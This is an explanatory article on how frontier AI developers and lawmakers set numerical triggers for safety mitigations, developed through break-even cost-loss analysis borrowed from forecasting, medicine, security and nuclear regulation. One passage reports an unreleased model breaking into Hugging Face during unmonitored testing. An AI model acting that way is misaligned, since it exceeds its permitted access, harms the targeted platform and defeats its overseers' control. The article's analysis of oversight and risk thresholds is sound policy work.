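# Setting numerical risk thresholds for safety mitigations in frontier AI safety frameworks

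## Safety frameworks and the numbers in them

A frontier AI safety framework is a set of rules that a developer of highly capable AI models writes for itself and publishes. The developer names the catastrophic risks it will test for, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking critical computer systems, and states what it will do if a model proves dangerous. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller developers have since written their own.

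Most of them did so after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them. For the most part, each company could still choose its own thresholds and the units to measure them in.

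Legislators have since given the frameworks, and therefore the numbers in them, some legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways they have done so. A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

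### How a trigger leads to a mitigation

The core of a safety framework is a promise that the developer will take a certain step (the mitigation) if a certain finding (the trigger) turns up. The mitigation can be any countermeasure, such as using software to block dangerous requests, limiting access to approved customers, tightening security around the model's files, delaying a release, or pausing training.

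In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, describes the promise as having two stages. A developer first checks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or train it further. Agreeing on this process in advance lets a company avoid both paying for heavy safeguards years too early and starting to design them after the danger has arrived. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group handles the second stage. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

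In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused work on the model. From 7 August it also ran a new monitoring system whenever Astra used tools (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. This process can fail at its first step, judging what a model can do. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. Nobody was monitoring that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated its capabilities.

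### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Triggers come in different units, and the unit decides how much guesswork lies between the number and the harm.

Compute thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, for much the same purpose. Anyone with the training records can check a compute figure, and models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends compute only as a first filter, because better algorithms let developers build risky systems with less compute, and many large models have only benign abilities.

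A capability threshold describes something a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, a model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to break in through them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human direction. Most developers use thresholds of this type because they can test for an ability today. These tests don't account for who will have access to the model, what defenders will do, or how many people want to cause the harm.

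Risk thresholds set a limit on what people care about, the probability of harm combined with its size. In aviation, the textbook example, regulators require designers of large airliners to keep each catastrophic failure condition to roughly one in a billion flight hours or rarer. Regulators can set this limit because aviation has decades of data on how parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that this type of threshold has the most direct link to harm, but holds that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI well enough to apply one.

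Developers' safety frameworks contain few numerical risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice, and some of the frameworks have changed since. Their argument for writing a tolerance down does not depend on the scores. A company that never states a tolerance still has one, implicit in the mitigations it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it or notice when it loosens.

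Meta uses another type of threshold, based on outcomes. It identifies outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios that lead to them, and tests whether a model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This links tests to harms more closely than a list of capabilities alone does, but it still does not include a probability.

### Marginal risk, uplift and residual risk

A trigger needs a point of comparison, whatever its unit. People could look up dangerous chemistry long before chatbots existed, so a developer can learn little about its model from the total risk of a chemical attack. Marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds compared with a stated baseline, is the useful measure.

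Uplift is a narrower measure of how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Suppose that 5 in 100 biology students can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 in 100 can do it when they also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of three, and a developer who reports it should say which. Neither figure is the probability of harm, which also depends on whether someone wants to make a weapon, obtains the materials and completes all the other steps.

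Both quantities depend on the baseline, and developers disagree about what it should be. In its current policy, Anthropic measures a model's help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta, according to the Frontier Model Forum, counts only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Microsoft compares its models with everything now available, including models that anyone can download. The same model can therefore look dangerous under Anthropic's baseline and unremarkable under Meta's, even if both developers agree about what it can do.

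A moving baseline is vulnerable to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a developer accepts any model that adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of a disaster, measured against the models already on the market. Ten successive releases that each add 0.1 points would all pass, even though together they add a full percentage point. A fixed baseline captures the total increase, but it can lead a careful company to withhold a model whose capabilities are already widely sold by others. This is one reason some developers make their commitments depend partly on what rivals do.

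Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. If a model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of harm, and a filter on dangerous requests removes four fifths of that, the residual probability is 1 in 5,000. The frameworks describe acceptable residual risk in words, not numbers. OpenAI checks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" them. Two honest reviewers could apply any of these phrases to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

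### The numbers in use in December 2026

Safety frameworks and related laws contain numbers, but rarely in the places where a risk threshold would require them. Some of these numbers may no longer apply, so it is worth checking them before use.

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite, saying that most of the document went back to December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. A search in December 2026 found no new version, so the 2025 figures remain the current ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, deals with European and Californian legal requirements and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, relies on legal compute thresholds. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its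 approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model may move from research to internal use and then to the public. At each stage reviewers judge whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This procedure is fuller than the earlier one, but the post doesn't define "sufficient" numerically.

Anthropic, by contrast, replaced its entire policy in February 2026 and then revised it four times by July. The newest version we found is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

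California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act largely into line with California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York seems to have changed its number more to match California's law than because of any new estimate of harm. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The British government's National Risk Register reserves "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds.

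Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory figure. It uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats as an example. It comes closest to specifying an amount of harm in its trigger for novel weapons, which covers weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

These figures define which harms a framework must cover, but they do not require any action by themselves. The developer then writes a separate trigger for each harm.

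**Rates of AI progress.** These are proper triggers, and they address the worry that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up until safeguards cannot keep pace. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

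The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic's general reason for concern is that such a trend would probably accelerate further, but it does not explain why it chose a factor of two.

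That factor has already mattered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American securities regulators it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not on what current ones have shown. Days earlier METR, an independent research organisation, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's baseline differs from the one in the policy, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a trigger at 1.4 would have been below the whole interval and a trigger at 3 above it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly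 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it brings about a full generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is lower, a doubling rather than a fivefold speed-up, and its response is heavier security, logging and review. It makes sense to attach the stricter response to the higher threshold, but neither company shows how it chose the response to match its threshold.

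**Test scores.** xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets two thresholds based on test scores. Before deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as those about biological weapons, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Scores are easy to audit, but it is also easy to set the threshold at an odd level, since a model that lies in 49 of 100 trials would pass. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, but gives no figures for them.

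| Source | Number | What it triggers | Reason given for the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Size of harm* | | | | |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Defines the risks a large developer's framework must cover | None in the statute | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in the 2025 bill; since aligned with California | Defines the risks the act covers | None in the statute | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
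| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Defines which capabilities OpenAI tracks | None | Version 2 (April 2025); rewrite announced, none found |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Existing weapons safeguards, extended to more uses | None beside the trigger | Version 3.4 (July 2026), newest found |
| *Rate of progress* | | | | |
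| Anthropic, AI research | Double the baseline rate | Security research, logging of critical development work, alignment tests, outside review | General concern about acceleration; none for "double" | Version 3.4; Anthropic says it has met the threshold |
| OpenAI, self-improvement | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | Halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | None | Version 2; rewrite announced, none found |
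| *Test score* | | | | |
| xAI, restricted queries | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 | Condition for deployment | None | August 2025 text; later revision possible |
| xAI, honesty | Dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 trials on MASK | Condition for deployment | None | August 2025 text; later revision possible |

The table contains no probability of harm. It lists sizes of harm without their likelihood, along with rates and scores that aren't tied to a harm. California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" implies a likelihood but doesn't specify one.

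Developers have a defence for this. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum writes that nuclear engineers can count past component failures, while AI developers mostly have to ask experts, and that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, since that is a matter for public debate. These are fair reasons for wide error bars, but they do less to explain a figure given without reasons, because a company that picks 1 in 20 or a factor of two has already made a judgement, whether or not it explains it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at a sum at least a hundred times the one in California's definition, and OpenAI uses both. Anyone who has to set the next trigger, or judge an existing one, needs to know why the number is not ten times higher or lower.

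## The break-even probability: when a mitigation is worth its cost

When risk reaches a trigger threshold, the developer must spend money or give up something useful to mitigate it. One way to set the threshold is to work out how likely the harm must be for the mitigation to be worth that sacrifice. This is the break-even probability, p*. Weather forecasters, doctors and regulators have used versions of it for decades.

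### Deriving the rule

Suppose a developer's model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The developer is considering misuse classifiers (software that detects and blocks dangerous requests) and identity checks for customers who work in biology. Together, they would have a mitigation cost, C, of $200 million a year, including the income lost when they block legitimate work. They would prevent 70 per cent of the attacks that the model would otherwise make possible, so their effect, r, is 0.7. An attack would cause a loss, L, of $100 billion. None of these figures is an estimate for a real model.

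The remaining quantity is the added probability, p: the yearly chance of such an attack that exists because of the model, before the mitigation. Without the package, the expected harm each year is p × L. With it, the expected harm falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the developer also pays C. The package is the better choice when

p × (1 − r) × L + C < p × L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

The left side is the expected harm that the package prevents. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability:

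p* = C / (r × L)

In the example, this is $200 million divided by $70 billion, or about 0.29 per cent a year, roughly 1 in 350. If the model adds 1 per cent a year to the chance of an attack, the package prevents $700 million of expected harm for $200 million. If the model adds 0.1 per cent, the package prevents only $70 million and costs more than it saves.

Anyone who disputes the 0.29 per cent trigger has to say which input is wrong. To defend a trigger ten times higher, for instance, they would have to argue that the package costs $2 billion, that an attack would cost only $10 billion, that the package stops only 7 per cent of attacks, or some combination of these.

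| Change to the example | Break-even probability per year | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29% | 1 in 350 |
| Cost doubles to $400 million | 0.57% | 1 in 175 |
| Loss doubles to $200 billion | 0.14% | 1 in 700 |
| Effect doubles from 0.35 to 0.7 | Falls from 0.57% to 0.29% | 1 in 175 to 1 in 350 |
| Effect rises from 0.7 to 1, its maximum | 0.20% | 1 in 500 |

Doubling the cost doubles p*, while doubling the loss or the effect halves it. But the effect cannot double from 0.7, because its maximum is 1, where the mitigation prevents all of the harm. Even a package that did so would not be worth its cost if the model added less than 1 in 500 to the annual probability of the harm.

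The loss, L, can usually vary much more. If L were $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe, the same package would break even only at 29 per cent a year. If L were $300 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the break-even probability would be about 0.1 per cent a year. A developer therefore has to specify the harm before it debates the precise value of p.

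The rule treats a dollar of cost and a dollar of expected harm as equal. Some safety regulators give more weight to harm, requiring a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The rule also treats p as known, but in practice a developer estimates p from test results that can be wrong.

### Weather forecasts and the long run

Meteorologists call their version of the rule the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone faces a possible weather event, such as ice on a road, and can either pay C for protection or risk losing L. In the simplest version, protection always works, so r is 1 and the break-even probability is C divided by L. If gritting a road costs a town $2,000 and an ungritted icy night costs it $20,000, the town should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10 per cent. In 1955 the meteorologists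 Thompson and Brier showed that this policy minimises average expense over many such decisions.

Allan Murphy and others later used the model to work out what a forecast is worth. Without one, the town can only grit every night or never grit, whichever is cheaper on average. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, explains in its guidance that a forecast can add the most value when C divided by L equals the usual frequency of the event. Gritting every night and never gritting then cost the same on average, so the town gains most from knowing which nights will be icy. Similarly, a developer gains most from better estimates of p when its current estimates are close to p*. If every credible estimate in the running example lay between 1 and 5 per cent, a more precise estimate would not change the decision to adopt the package.

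The comparison with weather is weaker over the long run. A town grits its roads often enough to find out within a few winters whether its policy saves money. A developer that did nothing about a 1 in 350 yearly risk of an attack would have about a 75 per cent chance of getting through a century without one, so it could learn almost nothing from its record about whether it had made the right choice.

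At break-even, the expected harm is about $286 million a year, but most years would have no loss and a rare year would have a loss of $100 billion. Stephenson (2025) extends the cost-loss model to cover the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value. A developer or government that would pay extra to avoid a rare $100 billion loss should adopt the package at a probability somewhat below p*.

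Roulston and Smith (2004), by contrast, found a reason to set the threshold above C divided by L. In their model, users become less likely to act on a warning as false alarms accumulate, so a forecaster can do more good by warning only at higher probabilities. The advantage of a higher threshold was greatest when forecasters could often be highly confident and users were moderately intolerant of false alarms. AI safeguards might have a similar problem. If a developer blocks so many harmless requests that its customers start looking for ways round the classifiers, r could fall below the 0.7 the developer had counted on.

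### Treatment thresholds in medicine

A doctor often has to decide on a treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is the better choice. Call the net benefit of treating a sick patient B and the net harm of treating a healthy one H. The threshold is then

H / (H + B)

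If a drug does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, the doctor should prescribe it once the chance of disease passes 1 in 10.

The medical threshold is the same rule as p*. Suppose a mitigation costs C whether or not an attack is coming. If no attack is coming, the developer wastes C, so H equals C. If one is coming, the mitigation saves r × L on average but still costs C, so B equals r × L − C. H and B add up to r × L, so the medical threshold becomes C / (r × L).

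In the medical version, healthy patients suffer a drug's side effects. Similarly, vaccine researchers bear a burden when a classifier refuses their questions. C should include this burden even if it never appears in the developer's accounts.

The original model did not account for treatments that sometimes fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) added that possibility, which r represents here. The possibility of failure raises the threshold, so a doctor needs to be more confident of the diagnosis before giving a drug that works half the time than before giving an equally harmful one that always works.

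Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the idea to a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. Because tests can injure patients and give wrong results, the paper sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where a result could change the decision. A developer could apply the same reasoning before commissioning an expensive uplift study. If it would adopt the safeguards whatever the study found, it should adopt them without waiting for the study.

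### Break-even analysis in security and regulation

Governments tend to use break-even analysis when they can't estimate a benefit directly. They work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then consider whether that is plausible. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends the method in Circular A-4, its guide to assessing regulations. When an agency cannot put a monetary value on important benefits, it should calculate how small they could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The office rescinded a 2023 revision in February 2025, so the 2003 text is in force again, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

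Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied the method to American counterterrorism spending. They estimated that by 2009 this spending was $75 billion a year higher than before the September 2001 attacks. Federal departments accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local government for $10 billion. They assumed that the older security measures and a more watchful public had cut the risk by 50 per cent, and that the new spending had removed a further 45 per cent.

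For attacks that each cause $100 million of damage, the break-even result is $75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million), or 1,667 attacks a year. This is a frequency because a probability cannot be greater than one. It amounts to more than four attacks a day, each on the scale of the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing.

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
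| $100 million | A small successful attack, on a high estimate | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | None given | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the spending. They assumed that all security measures together removed 95 per cent of the risk, and they left out costs such as airport delays and private security. This is a useful way to handle uncertain inputs, because if a measure still looks like poor value when every uncertain figure is set in its favour, its defenders can't justify it by disputing those figures.

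They can still dispute the loss. Someone who expects a nuclear attack every 20 years could use the last row to justify the whole budget. Mueller and Stewart reply that such a person should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. There is also little reason to assume that a general security budget would reduce that risk by the same 45 per cent. Each value of r applies to a particular mitigation and harm, so a developer cannot reuse it for a different scenario.

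The calculation also has a problem with its baseline. Mueller and Stewart define the attack rate as the rate without the new spending but with the older measures still in place. Those measures have already removed half of the original risk, so removing another 45 points of the original 100 removes 90 per cent of what is left, and r should be 0.9. The break-even point then falls to 833 attacks a year. That is still more than two a day, so their conclusion holds, but in a closer case a factor of two could reverse the decision.

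The harm can also be measured in deaths. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, valued a saved life at $15 million and found that the $72 billion spent on counterterrorism in 2016 would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to break even. It noted that Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 2001. But those deaths occurred with security measures in place, so they do not show how many people would have died without them. A developer that added safeguards and then saw no attacks would face the same problem, because it could not tell whether p was low or whether p was high and the safeguards had worked.

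### What makes a break-even figure persuasive

A low break-even point does not prove that a measure is worthwhile. The US Justice Department calculated that its rule against rape in prisons would justify its cost if it prevented 1,671 of an estimated 260,000 cases a year, or about 0.6 per cent. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) broadly approved of the method but objected that the department should have explained why the rule would prevent at least that many. Similarly, the low break-even probability of 1 in 350 in the running example is not evidence that a particular model's risk exceeds it.

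Sunstein considers break-even analysis most useful when an agency can set a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If even the lowest credible estimate of p is above p*, the developer should adopt the mitigation without waiting for a better estimate. If even the highest is below p*, the developer should not adopt it. When there is no such bound, an agency can look for a comparable case that already has a value. If there is none, it can at least state the conditions under which the measure's benefits would justify its cost.

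One of Sunstein's examples is a rule that costs $5 billion and is meant to reduce the risk of a $1 trillion financial crisis. The rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of a crisis by half a percentage point. An agency that cannot tell whether the true reduction is larger or smaller knows what it needs to estimate, but still cannot tell whether the rule is worth its cost. Critics say that in such cases officials might as well flip a coin. Sunstein concedes that the objection has considerable force, but replies that stating the break-even condition lets other people challenge it and lets the agency revisit it when better evidence arrives.

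In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomed break-even analysis, provided it did not divert attention and resources from measuring benefits properly. That is a real risk for AI developers, because dividing C by r × L takes minutes, while estimating p may take months. RAND, an American research organisation, has used break-even analysis for spending on AI research, where the benefits are similarly hard to measure. In such cases, the best use of p* is to show how precise the estimate of p needs to be.

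### A ladder of mitigations

Developers rarely choose between one mitigation and nothing. They can add classifiers, then identity checks, then tighter access, and each step costs more. The rule extends to this case if each further step has to pay for its own extra cost with its own extra effect:

break-even probability of a step = extra cost / (extra effect × L)

Suppose the invented developer's first step is its $200 million package, and the second is to admit biology customers only after inspecting their laboratories in person. The second step would cost another $400 million a year and raise the total effect from 0.7 to 0.8. Suppose also that the model adds 1 per cent a year to the probability of an attack.

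| | First step: classifiers and identity checks | Second step: laboratory inspections | Both as one package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per year | $200 million | $400 million | $600 million |
| Extra effect | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm prevented at p = 1% | $700 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| Net gain | $500 million | −$300 million | $200 million |
| Break-even probability per year | 0.29% | 4% | 0.75% |

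The first step passes easily, but the second fails because it would cost $400 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. The two together still appear to pass because the gain from the first step exceeds the loss on the second. A developer that assessed only the combined package would therefore adopt the inspections and lose $300 million a year compared with stopping after the first step. The ladder also gives the developer two triggers, so it should adopt the classifiers and identity checks above 0.29 per cent and add the inspections only above 4 per cent.

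How much a step reduces risk depends on what is already in place. On their own, the inspections might stop a third of attacks, which gives a break-even probability of 1.2 per cent. If the first step has already removed 70 per cent of the risk, the inspections can stop only a third of the remaining 30 per cent, or 10 per cent of the original risk, and the break-even probability rises to 4 per cent. A supplier who quotes the stand-alone figure makes the inspections look more than three times as effective as they would be.

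In a 2008 paper quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors in American aviation reduced risk by 16.67 per cent for $40 million a year. Federal air marshals, armed officers who travel on passenger flights, reduced it by 1.67 per cent for $900 million. For an attack that costs $200 billion, as in September 2001, the doors would break even at a yearly attack probability of about 0.12 per cent, the marshals at about 27 per cent, and the two together at 2.6 per cent. Someone who put the probability at 5 per cent could therefore defend the combined budget of $940 million, even though the marshals would cost far more than the harm they were expected to prevent.

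Stewart and Mueller later assessed a different combination of measures in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*. They considered cutting the marshals' budget by 75 per cent to $300 million, doubling a programme for armed pilots to $44 million, and fitting every American airliner with a second barrier for when the cockpit door is open, at $13.5 million a year. Those figures imply a saving of about $865 million a year. They evaluated each measure within the full set of security layers, which is how a developer should assess its own safeguards.

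Some steps work only in combination. For example, logging suspicious conversations does nothing unless someone reads the logs, and reviewers need logs to read. Each step would fail the break-even test if assessed alone. The developer should treat such a pair as a single step, or compare every possible combination of steps and choose the one with the highest net gain.

### Mistakes in applying the rule

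**Mixing per-model and per-year probabilities.** C in the running example is a yearly cost, so p has to be a yearly probability. Suppose an expert estimates that a model will raise the chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points over its two years in service. That is about 0.25 percentage points a year, slightly below the break-even of 0.29, so the package is not quite worth its cost. Comparing the two-year figure with the yearly break-even would wrongly make the package appear worthwhile.

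A developer can make the opposite error when one mitigation covers several models. If it sells four models that each add 0.1 per cent a year to the risk, and the same $200 million system protects all of them, the relevant figure is the combined 0.4 per cent. Each model would fall below the trigger if judged separately, just as successive releases can each pass when compared with a moving baseline while the total risk grows.

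Costs need the same care, because a small cost per use can add up to a large total. Sunstein criticised the Justice Department for expressing the cost of accessible toilets per visit, in one case about $2.20. At $2 a visit, two visits a day over 300 working days would cost $1,200 a year for each employee. Similarly, a safeguard that costs a tenth of a cent per query would cost $200 million over 200 billion queries.

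**Using the total risk.** Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack from all sources is 1 per cent, and the model accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that. The package has no effect on attackers who never use the model. It prevents 70 per cent of the added 0.1 points, which is worth $70 million a year. Someone who applied the 70 per cent to the full 1 per cent would value the package at $700 million. A developer who compares C with p × L also overstates the benefit, though by less, because the package leaves 30 per cent of the added risk in place.

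A break-even calculation can be wrong because it counts the same thing twice. *The threshold model revisited* describes a version of this error in medicine. Doctors define some diseases partly by the outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent. Those outcomes then enter the calculation through both the probability of disease and the value placed on health, and the classic threshold no longer applies. A developer would make a similar mistake if it defined the harm as an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, estimated p for attacks of that size, and then reduced L to allow for the chance that an attack kills fewer.

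Double counting can also make a good mitigation look poor. If testers estimate p while the classifiers are running, the estimate already includes their effect, so an original 1 per cent would appear as 0.3 per cent. Multiplying by r again would value the package at $210 million a year, when it actually prevents $700 million a year in expected harm. The developer would then think the benefit barely exceeds the $200 million cost and might switch the package off.

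## Choosing between a cost comparison and a fixed limit

The break-even probability rises with the cost of the mitigation, so a developer that relies on this probability will accept more risk when safeguards are expensive. The main alternative is a fixed limit on risk, set in advance. A developer that cannot get below the limit does not release the model, whatever the mitigation costs. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants have used such limits for decades, often together with a cost comparison.

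### How older industries set their limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands. For a member of the public, a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE made the public's limit ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them for the good of society. It justified the 1 in a million limit by pointing out that people take risks of about that size when they use gas and electricity or fly.

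The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from everyday dangers. Under its safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face, an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission reasoned that neighbours should bear no significant extra risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), it also compared nuclear power with coal to see how much risk society accepts for the same benefit.

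Aviation regulators derived their limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition from accident records. According to European guidance on the rule, serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from all systems combined in every 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

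An AI developer can't simply borrow one of these numbers. The 1 in a million figure, which Koessler and colleagues found in several industries, limits the risk to one person. If a model added 1 percentage point to the annual chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 Americans, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. In a population of about 340 million, each person's risk would be roughly 1 in 3.4 million. That is below the limit, so the model would count as broadly acceptable.

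Regulators therefore use a separate limit for societal risk, the probability that a single event kills many people. HSE treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year, and the model just described would pose fifty times that risk. But societal limits vary widely by industry and country. One survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

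Regulators also disagree about whether one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear regulator cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. HSE instead preferred inspectors to use expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. It stated this preference in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, advice on major chemical accidents that it has since withdrawn.

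### A ceiling with a cost comparison below it

British safety law combines a fixed limit with a cost comparison. An operator must bring an intolerable risk below the limit almost regardless of cost. Below the limit, it must adopt any further measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty goes back to Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner's death. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, quotes the court's ruling that risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it.

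Let F be the disproportion factor, the most that a developer must be willing to spend to prevent one dollar of expected harm. The developer must then adopt a mitigation unless C is greater than F × p × r × L, and the trigger becomes

C / (F × r × L)

HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors HSE gave to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In the running example, a factor of 2 lowers the trigger from 0.29 to 0.14 per cent, and a factor of 10 lowers it to 0.029 per cent, about 1 in 3,500.

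Suppose a regulator adds a ceiling of 0.1 per cent a year on the risk that remains after mitigation. With a factor of 10 below the ceiling, the combined rule gives these results for the $200 million package:

| Added probability before the package | After the package | Cost per dollar of expected harm prevented | Cost comparison alone | Ceiling with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.006% | $14 | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |
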